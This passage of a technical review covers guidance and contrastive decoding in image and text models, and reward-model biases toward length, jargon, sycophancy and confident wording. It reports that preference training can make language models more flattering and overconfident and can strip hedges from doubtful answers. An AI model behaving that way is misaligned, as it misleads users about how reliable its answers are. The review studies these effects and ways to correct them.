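The total disagreement is the sum of the squared differences between the prompted and blank-prompt predictions along the path that leads to an image, with a weight for each noise level. Images become rarer if their paths run through regions where the two predictions differ strongly. The factor w (w − 1) rises from 2 at w = 2 to 72 at w = 9, so the penalty grows much faster than w.

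A test of the formula used ten points arranged in a circle, with a prompt that makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. The four should remain equally common at any w, but at w = 9 the rarest appeared only a tenth as often as the most common. The two at the ends of the group, next to the less likely points, nearly vanished.

The formula also explains some of the excess colour. With a constant w and a standard noise schedule, the noisiest steps count about 200 times as much as the least noisy ones, and the noisiest steps determine an image's layout and overall colour. Jiang and Ma moved most of the guidance to the middle steps while keeping the total the same. At a nominal w of 23, saturation fell from 0.469 under constant guidance to 0.332, close to that of real photographs. The CLIP score rose from 30.64 to 31.39.

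Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, drop the assumption that the blank-prompt model is accurate. Images made without a prompt are usually poor, so the researchers represent the blank-prompt model as one broad blob and the prompted model as several distinct clusters. In this simplified setting, they could calculate the effect of guidance exactly. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall average by w, which exaggerates whatever sets that cluster apart. It also pulls samples towards one central image, which the generator would produce from starting noise of all zeros.

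Pfrommer and colleagues tested the second prediction on FLUX, a large text-to-image model, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As the guidance weight w rose, the version that matched the central image became more common, but the other never vanished. The theory predicts this too, because the pull towards the centre has an upper limit. The researchers add that guidance may become less useful if blank-prompt models improve.

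### Guiding with a weaker copy of the same model

That last point suggests that guidance works partly because the blank-prompt model is bad. Karras and colleagues had made this argument in detail. For the generator they studied, EDM2-S, FID is 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. Subtracting the blank-prompt prediction therefore moves the image both towards its prompt and away from the worse model's mistakes.

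They trace those mistakes to the way diffusion models learn. Training heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to a real image, so a model of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A weaker model spreads it even more widely, so the difference between the two models' predictions points from broken images towards realistic ones.

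To keep this benefit without exaggerating the prompt, Karras and colleagues replaced the blank-prompt model with a weaker version of the main one and gave both the same prompt. They call this autoguidance and note that it resembles contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small language model's predictions from a large one's. Their weak model was one size smaller and had one-sixteenth of the training. With this weaker model, FID fell from 2.56 to 1.34 at w = 2.1, while ordinary guidance reached 2.23 at best. Autoguidance also kept more of the variety in composition and style.

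Not every kind of weakness made a useful novice. A novice of the same size as the main model but with less training gave an FID of 1.51, and a smaller but fully trained one gave 2.13. Training the novice on less data didn't seem to help, and neither did storing its weights at lower precision, even when the main model's weights were already imprecise.

To find out what makes a weakness useful, Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged the same generator. One kind of damage was dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units, and the other was extra noise in the input images. They damaged the main model slightly and the weak model twice as much.

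| Damage to main model | Damage to weak model | FID of main model alone | FID of weak model alone | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55, at w = 2.25 |
| 10% extra noise | 20% extra noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56, at w = 2 |
| 5% dropout | 20% extra noise | 4.98 | 9.73 | no improvement |
| 10% extra noise | 10% dropout | 3.96 | 15.00 | no improvement |

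When both models had the same kind of damage, guidance undid almost all of it, bringing the FID close to the undamaged generator's 2.56. Simple arithmetic may explain why the best w was close to 2. If damage shifts the prediction in proportion to the dose, the main model's prediction is one unit away from the undamaged prediction, and the weak model's is two units away in the same direction. Extrapolating at w = 2 doubles the main model's prediction and subtracts the weak model's, which leaves an error of 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

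The mismatched pairs gained nothing even though the weak model was much worse than the main one, so a large difference in quality isn't enough. By the same arithmetic, subtracting a model with noise damage enlarges an error caused by dropout instead of canceling it, and adds a reversed version of the noise error.

The results in *In-situ Autoguidance* (Gu and Hou, 2025) support this explanation. The main model was the undamaged EDM2-S, and the weak model was the same network with 10% dropout. Gu and Hou present the method as a baseline that needs no second model, and they expected it to work especially well because the two networks share all their weights. It scored no better than leaving guidance off. FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance, and FD-DINOv2, a similar distance that relies on a different image-recognition network, worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. The undamaged model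 doesn't make dropout errors, so the subtraction had no shared errors to cancel.

The gap between the two models points towards quality only when the weak model makes the same errors as the strong model, but larger. Even then, separately trained models differ by chance, for example in their random starting weights, so the shared errors must be large enough to stand out from these differences.

Human novices may often fail the condition that they make the same mistakes as experts, only more often. A medical student who overlooks the same faint lesions as a specialist, but more often, meets it, while one who confuses two technical terms that no specialist would confuse does not. Subtracting the second student's answers teaches a model to avoid a mistake that specialists don't make, without reducing the mistakes they do make. An early version of the same model is more likely to meet the condition,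 since it learned the same task from the same data with less training.

### A visible artifact and a known target

Engineers could reduce oversaturation because they could see it in the pictures, measure it as a single number and compare that number with the one for real photographs. They had reason to suspect the parallel part of the gap, because multiplying pixel values is a familiar way to increase contrast. Nobody has a similar formula for the direction in which an answer gains jargon without becoming more correct, and expert answers may contain artifacts that nobody has thought to measure.

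Karras and colleagues also used real photographs to set w. They searched for the value that gave the lowest FID, which requires a large collection of examples of what the generator should produce. No such collection exists for questions that no expert can answer reliably. Experts' own answers can't replace it, because a score based on similarity to those answers would penalise a model for improving on them.

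An oversaturated image also usually still shows the intended subject. When Sadat and colleagues ran a classifier on generated ImageNet pictures, it identified the intended class 97% of the time with ordinary guidance and 96% with their method. In text, however, an artifact can replace the correct answer, as jargon did in the three-answer example.

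## Subtracting a small language model from a large one

Contrastive decoding applies the same kind of subtraction to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to produce repetitive text, while random sampling tends to produce text that drifts off topic.

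Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that small models have both problems more often than large ones. They therefore contrast a large model (the expert) with a small one from the same family (the novice, or "amateur" in their terms). One of their pairs has 13 billion and 125 million parameters, or weights. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run both models on the text so far.
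2. Discard every token that the expert considers far less likely than its top choice.
3. For each remaining token, subtract the novice's log-probability from the expert's to get the gap.
4. Prefer the tokens with the largest gaps.

In the paper's opening example, the expert gives high probabilities to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text has already used. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the method chooses "1961" because the gap between the large and small models' log-probabilities is larger for that word.

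The fourth step ranks the surviving tokens by the gap alone and gives no extra weight to the expert's own log-probability. This is the limit of the extrapolation formula as w grows, because the gap increasingly outweighs the expert's log-probability.

### Why the method needs a threshold

Suppose the expert gives an obvious next token a probability of 0.90 and the novice gives it 0.85. The gap in log probability is ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. An unusual token has a probability of 0.05 under the expert and 0.005 under the novice, so its gap is ln(10) = 2.30. Ranking by the gap alone puts the unusual token first, even though it is 18 times less likely than the obvious one under the expert.

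Smaller values of w also shift probability towards the unusual token. The table treats all other tokens as one.

| Next token | Novice | Expert | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 85% | 90% | 83% | 65% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Unusual | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 83% | 2.30 |
| All others | 14.5% | 5% | 3% | 1% | under 1% | −1.06 |

If the obvious token is correct, the expert is right more often than the novice, but extrapolating any distance past the expert lowers accuracy. The unusual token gains probability for the same reason the jargon-laden answer did in the earlier example.

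The method's second step, the plausibility threshold, prevents this. Li and colleagues keep only tokens with at least 0.1 times the probability of the expert's top token. In the example the cutoff is 0.09, which removes the unusual token and leaves the obvious one to be chosen. But the cutoff falls when the expert's top token is less probable. If that token had a probability of only 0.40, the cutoff would be 0.04, and a token at 0.05 would be kept and could be chosen.

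Li and colleagues report real cases of both problems. In the "1961" example, the expert assigns the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the novice assigns it 8 in 100 trillion. The resulting gap of 10.6 is far larger than that of any sensible continuation. In the other case, both models are about 99% sure that "unic" continues as "unicorn", so the right ending has a gap of only 0.0006.

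Without the threshold, the subtraction eliminated repetition, the flaw it was meant to remove, but it did so by producing gibberish. The score for avoiding repeated phrases rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0. MAUVE, a score of up to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

With the threshold in place, human judges preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as a standard sampling method for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Text can be coherent and fluent without being true. One sample from Li and colleagues continues a prompt about a video game released in 1991. It stays on topic but describes the game as an expansion pack released in 1992.

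The paper's analysis of Wikipedia text also suggests that this gap is much better at distinguishing human writing from repetitive text than from text sampled from a model. The expert's average log-probability per token is −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human writing, so ranking by probability favours repetition. The average gap is 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human writing, which reverses the order. But text sampled from a model has an average gap of 0.59, almost the same as human writing.

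### Better reasoning and worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the method makes answers more correct. They kept the threshold but used a moderate extrapolation strength, usually w = 1.5. The experts were LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the novice was a similar model with 1.5 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the models write out their reasoning first.

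| Expert's parameters | w = 1 | w = 1.25 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

As w increases, every expert improves at first and then gets worse. For the largest model, w = 1.25 adds 6.7 points and w = 2 loses 6.4. Extrapolating past the expert does produce more correct answers than the expert alone, but only for a short distance.

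Longer answers don't explain the gain. In a comparison of sampled answers, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 51.1% while average length went from 215 to 217 characters. The answers also copied less from the question. O'Brien and Lewis classified the mistakes on 100 problems by hand and found fewer missing steps (20 instead of 22) and misunderstandings (21 instead of 24), but more arithmetic slips (8 instead of 4). These counts are too small to prove much, but the method also slightly lowered the largest model's score on a separate test of plain sums, from 58.4% to 57.6%.

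Factual recall got worse with the method. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. O'Brien and Lewis found that the TriviaQA answer key rejected many correct answers. After adjusting for this, they still estimated a drop, from 85.8% to 83.7%.

The method also didn't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. On MATH, a much harder set of mathematics problems, the largest model scored 10.6% alone and 10.3% with contrastive decoding. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the novice, so it has little to amplify where the expert has learned almost nothing. This is a problem for using extrapolation on questions that no expert can answer.

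The choice of novice matters as much as w. With the largest model as expert, a fully trained novice of 7 billion parameters lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9%, while the same novice a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. Undertrained novices also worked well in autoguidance, the equivalent method for images. But a novice can be too crude, as when Li and colleagues used a simple model that predicts each token from the two before it. Text quality dropped because the novice's mistakes were unlike the expert's. In *EpiCoDe* (2025), one smaller novice cut accuracy on mathematics problems from around 57% to around 16% in two runs, and a novice the same size as the expert worked better.

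*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula with a single language model. As in image guidance, the expert is the model with the prompt and the novice is the same model without it. At w = 1.5, the largest LLaMA model's score rose from 79.7% to 84.2% on a set of easy science questions but fell from 73.3% to 71.8% on TriviaQA.

They also varied w on word problems, using two other models. With a small w, the models finished more often with an answer in the required format, and accuracy rose. With a large w, accuracy fell but the format stayed good, so checking only the format would not have revealed the drop.

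### Obvious answers that both models know

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) may explain some of the recall losses. In its example, a question's clues point plainly to bees, and both the small and large models give "Bees" a high probability. The large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rarer word to which the small model gives very little. Subtraction then makes "Invertebrates" the top answer, even though the clues describe something that can fly and many invertebrates can't.

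Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". It also affects text that is hardly a question, such as "President of the United States Joe Biden", where each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. The small model could predict these words too, so subtracting its full score brought the probability of each one close to zero.

The plausibility threshold only partly solves this problem. It protects "Bees" if the expert gives that word so much more probability than "Invertebrates" that "Invertebrates" falls below the cutoff. If both words survive, the subtraction still penalises the one to which the novice gives a high probability. A stricter threshold would protect more of the obvious answers, but would leave little variety in the text.

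The gap therefore measures what the expert knows and the novice doesn't, not what is true. Novices also know much of what experts know. With human labelers, the equivalent would be a medical model that diagnoses a rare infection instead of a common cold because students think of colds too.

### Fitting a trend over several model sizes

Chang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, contrastive decoding predicts the output of a much larger model. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, extrapolating from the novice through the expert gives the logits of a model of this size:

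log(size at w) = log(novice's size) + w [log(expert's size) − log(novice's size)]

For the LLaMA models with 1.5 and 65 billion parameters, w = 2 corresponds to about 2.8 trillion parameters. A real model of that size, trained in the same way, should do better on school problems than the 65-billion-parameter model. But O'Brien and Lewis's score at w = 2 was 6.4 points lower, which suggests that linear extrapolation fails well before w = 2.

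The result also assumes that the two models differ only in size. Chang and colleagues warn that if the models were trained on different texts, subtraction also reverses the small model's biases. If the small model mentions one politician unusually often, subtraction would push the output towards that politician's rival.

Two models can't reveal whether a trend bends, since a straight line fits any two points. Chang and colleagues therefore use several sizes from the same family, such as Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each candidate token they fit a curve that levels off:

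probability at size s = final level + a × exp(−b (s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and a, b and d set the curve's shape. They fit this curve to the token's probability if it falls as models grow, and to the probability of *not* choosing the token if it rises. "Bees" and "Invertebrates" can then both become more likely as models grow, with "Bees" levelling off higher. To limit computation, they retrain the small model so that the usual subtraction yields the probabilities at which the curves level off.

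The fitted curves were tested on questions where the expert already had the correct answer among its 20 likeliest tokens. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, the largest Pythia expert scored 65.8% alone, 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the fitted curves. The curves' advantage depended on how obvious the answers were. On a set of science questions, they beat contrastive decoding by 87.4% to 86.2% when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. Without those facts, the two methods were almost level, at 63.2% and 63.3%. This pattern is expected if the problem with contrastive decoding is that it misses obvious answers.

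Results for other model families were mixed. With OPT models, plain contrastive decoding scored 70.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 69.5% for the curve-based method. In longer texts from OPT, using one sampling setting, the curve-based method reduced the share of names that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages from 36.0% to 32.3%, but severely repetitive continuations rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. A method that penalises obvious tokens less may allow more repetition, because repeating a phrase is also an obvious continuation.

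The lesson for work with human labelers is to collect answers from people at several skill levels, as the diagnosis study described earlier did. But more levels wouldn't expose every artifact. If answers got longer at each level, a fitted curve would predict even longer ones beyond the highest level.

### Testing the threshold without the contrast

Contrastive decoding combines the subtraction with a threshold that removes unlikely tokens, and an improvement could come from the threshold alone. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) made this argument about multimodal models, which take images as well as text and often mention objects that aren't in the picture. The threshold makes random sampling more like greedy decoding, which produces fewer of these mistakes.

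*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) tested a version of contrastive decoding on captions for 500 photographs. In this version, the novice is the same model with a degraded input, such as an image with added noise. The contrast is supposed to cancel guesses that the model makes without properly using the image. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better.

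| Decoding method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Threshold, plus contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Threshold, plus contrast with the least informative parts of the image | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The threshold alone beats the contrastive methods in five of six comparisons, and greedy decoding beats all of them. With 500 photographs, differences of a point or two could be chance, but the pattern is similar across all three models. Bendre and colleagues then kept the threshold but replaced the gap with random numbers of similar size. On LLaVA, this changed the result from 57.2% to 51.4% for the noisy-image contrast and from 51.8% to 51.5% for the other contrast.

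In a second experiment, LLaVA answered questions about whether particular objects were present in an image. When the model wrongly answered "yes", the noisy-image contrast pushed it further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. It pushed correct "yes" answers by about the same amount. Replacing each question's adjustment with the average adjustment raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%.

The reason seems to be that the novice still encodes too much of the relevant information. Bendre and colleagues could tell from its activations, with fair accuracy, whether the object was there. The subtraction therefore cancels much of that information, leaving mostly a general tilt towards "yes" caused by blurring the image, so a gap can be large and consistent but contain almost no information about the question.

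The results on word problems still hold despite these findings. O'Brien and Lewis mostly compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, and the threshold can't change a greedy choice because the top token always passes it. The rise from 51.0% to 56.8% must therefore come from the contrast. They also tested the threshold alone with random sampling. It improved single answers but didn't help when they sampled many answers and took the most common one, whereas the full method raised the score with 20 answers from 68.0% to 74.0%. Greedy decoding can't explain Li and colleagues' results either, since it gave a MAUVE score of only 0.05 in a setting where contrastive decoding gave 0.92.

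The difference probably lies in the novices. A small language model lacks reasoning skills that a large one has, so the gap between them can contain those skills. A model given a blurred photograph still has all its skills and some of the photograph's information.

### Contrasting a model before and after preference training

The novice can also be an earlier version of the expert. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces ConG, which starts with a small novice model of about 3 billion parameters. ConG turns this novice into the expert by training it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model. It then generates answers by contrasting the two models and trains a larger model on those answers.

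The strength setting, α, runs in the opposite direction from w. The score for each token is:

α log p_expert + (1 − α)(log p_expert − log p_novice)

The score depends only on the expert at α = 1 and only on the gap at α = 0. Dividing it by α gives the extrapolation formula with w = 1/α and doesn't change which token ranks highest. A smaller α therefore gives a stronger contrast, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed. ConG also applies a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

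Reward model scores were high for α between 0 and 0.5 (w of 2 or more) and dropped sharply for weaker contrasts. For training the larger model, the best values of α were between 0.3 and 0.5 (w between 2 and about 3.3). The small model's answers stayed about the same length across all values of α. So the contrast can improve the reward without making answers longer, at least when a threshold limits the choice of tokens.

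The larger model's results are harder to interpret. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on the contrastive answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed baseline model's. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 30.2 | 51.9 | +21.7 |
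| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 32.3 | 43.0 | +10.7 |
| Arena-Hard, raw win rate | 40.1 | 61.2 | +21.1 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 38.3 | 54.5 | +16.2 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.4 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 80.2 | −0.2 |

Correcting for length halves the gain on AlpacaEval 2, so the trained model's answers probably did get longer. This is compatible with the stable lengths of the small model's answers, because the contrast need not have added any words. DPO may have lengthened the small model's answers before any contrast, and the larger model would then have learned to write at that length.

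About half the AlpacaEval gain survives the correction, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports that a newer judge and a small sample of human raters ranked the methods in the same order. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely moved, which the paper presents as a success because competing methods made them worse. Small changes in these scores are also what we should expect. The novice and the expert share the same original training and differ only in their later preference training, so subtracting one from the other mostly isolates what the reward model scored highly. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses a similar contrast, between a model before and after it learns to follow instructions, to separate that ability from the knowledge the model already had.

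## Reward models that prefer length and jargon

Preference training with a reward model also extrapolates, although it doesn't subtract one model from another. The reward model learns what distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, and later training pushes a language model in that direction.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Training with a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the theoretical optimum is:

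log p_trained = log p_start + (1/β) × reward + constant

This is the extrapolation formula with the reward in place of the gap and 1/β in place of w − 1.

Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer of two answers wins 55% of the time. In the standard set-up, the longer answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. At β = 0.04, optimal training multiplies this difference by 25, to 5.0. If the starting model gave a short answer and a long one equally often, the optimal model gives the long one about 150 times as often as the short one. Real training moves in that direction but stops well short of the optimum. Training also multiplies the reward for correctness by the same factor as the reward for length, so the outcome depends on how much each feature contributes to the score.

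### Three early experiments on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training comes from longer answers. They used three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a single language model wrote both answers, one from a prompt that asked for a helpful answer and the other from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful one.

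| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

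To calculate the share in the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards for answers of a given length hardly rose, and nearly all the extra reward came from writing longer answers. The Stack figure may be higher partly because the answers before training were already close to the length limit.

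In the length-only runs, a formula that gives the highest score to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, replaced the reward model. The formula doesn't measure quality, yet training with it produced almost the same win rates as training with the learned reward.

The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only run's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The length-only reward also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing more. If so, the learned reward added little beyond length, but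 some of the added length was useful.

The preference data only mildly favored longer answers, which were chosen in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 for Stack, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.72 for WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest imbalance.

Singhal and colleagues tracked how the reward models' scores changed during training to find out why the models prefer length. On most pairs, the models barely distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. When they did make a strong prediction, right or wrong, they usually favored the longer answer. The WebGPT reward model picked the chosen answer only 61.5% of the time, so it had apparently learned little about quality that could outweigh length. Reward models may have the same problem on questions that experts find hard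 to judge, since the signal from correctness is weak there too.

### Testing reward models with rewritten answers

A correlation doesn't show whether a reward model responds to length itself or to something that tends to come with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore changed one feature of an answer at a time. They studied length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they built pairs in three steps:

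1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result to take the feature out again.

They then compared the second version with the third, leaving out the original answer. Rewriting changes an answer in unintended ways, and these changes partly cancel when both versions are rewrites.

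Four open reward models scored 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models gave the longer version the higher score 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. For both jargon and vagueness, their scores went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

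The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon, at 47.5%, whereas people clearly disliked it. Training on such a reward wouldn't directly increase jargon, but it would do little to stop jargon from increasing along with something else the reward model favours.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, but they rejected jargon in most of the pairs built to isolate it. As in the earlier example of length and knowledge, the feature accompanies good answers without making them good. However, the raters were crowdworkers, and specialists might have wanted the technical terms. The raters' preferences also don't measure correctness.

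To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose the altered answer | Change in disagreement with people |
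|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The new pairs teach the reward model to treat a feature as a sign of a rejected answer, whether or not people dislike that feature. This helps with jargon, which people disliked, but it can't help with structure, where the reward models already agreed with people, or with sycophancy, which the reward models chose less often than people did.

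Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A model's win rate with such judges can therefore rise when the model becomes more flattering.

### The penalty for expressing doubt

Extrapolating from novices to experts could make a model hedge too much, because experts hedge more than novices in some fields. Reward models tend to discourage hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score answers worded in 30 ways to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

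The data behind this reward model show a much milder pattern. Hedges appear in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters may have had good reason to choose fewer hedged answers, since answers that express doubt are often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models how sure they were, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. But a reward model should penalize an answer for being wrong, and a wrong answer is less harmful with a hedge than without one.

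In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before both right and wrong answers and scored them with five reward models, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

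If a reward model penalises hedging in right and wrong answers alike, training removes it from both, and readers can no longer tell which answers are doubtful. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The original models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), such training also makes models overstate their confidence in their answers, because reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality.

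Leaving out a hedge has much the same effect on readers as claiming to be sure. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain.

Removing a reward model's bias toward confidence can remove information about correctness. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and checked whether the rating a reward model preferred matched the answer's correctness. They then located the directions in the model's activations that represent stated confidence and subtracted them. In one reward model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model's preference for confidence had tracked correctness. Subtracting half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged.

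Where an answer key exists, developers can reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a probability q that its answer is right. The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared error of q, known as the Brier score. If the answer is actually right with probability p, then:

expected reward = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The method doesn't extend to questions that no expert can check, because someone has to know whether each answer was right.

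### Removing a known bias

The simplest fix for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token. Singhal and colleagues tried several versions of this. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the answers got shorter but won only 44% of comparisons against answers from ordinary training.

They also balanced the data so that the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. The model trained with this reward won 57% of comparisons against ordinary training, and its answers were much shorter (148 tokens instead of 257). On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, which stayed at 0.62. Removing length helps only if the data contain some other signal that the reward model can learn.

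A fixed penalty per token also treats the bias as linear in length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rises steadily for short answers, flattens for longer ones and sometimes dips for the longest. They then trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with these predictions. The corrected model was slightly less accurate overall. Its accuracy improved on pairs where the rejected answer was longer and fell where the chosen answer was longer.

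Zhao and colleagues interpret the loss in accuracy as a sign that the model stopped using length as a shortcut. Always picking the longer answer would be right for 58% of their test pairs. Their interpretation is plausible, but some of the longer answers may have been chosen for their content. Accuracy on preference pairs can't show whether the model stopped relying on length or lost information about the content.

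An earlier method uses a second model to capture the bias. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a large reward model together with a small one whose inputs contained random noise. The noise obscured the meaning of the text, so the small model could learn little except crude features such as length. After training, they discarded the small model and kept the large one.

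*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal regularisation to train reward models. It calls a reward model unbiased if its score would stay the same when only an irrelevant feature, such as length, changed. Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to obtain, so the method imposes a weaker condition. It sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty whenever the distribution of rewards differs between bins.

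An unbiased model meets this condition if length is irrelevant. But if longer answers are better on average because they contain more, the condition prevents the reward model's scores from fully reflecting that difference. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, so longer answers can still score higher on average if people chose them more often.

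Newer methods edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. Fein and colleagues compared the activations for long and short versions of the same correct answers and removed the direction that separated them. In an older reward model, the correlation between length and reward on a general test fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same approach failed for sycophancy. Whenever it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it either reduced agreement with users who were right as well or had some other harmful side effect.

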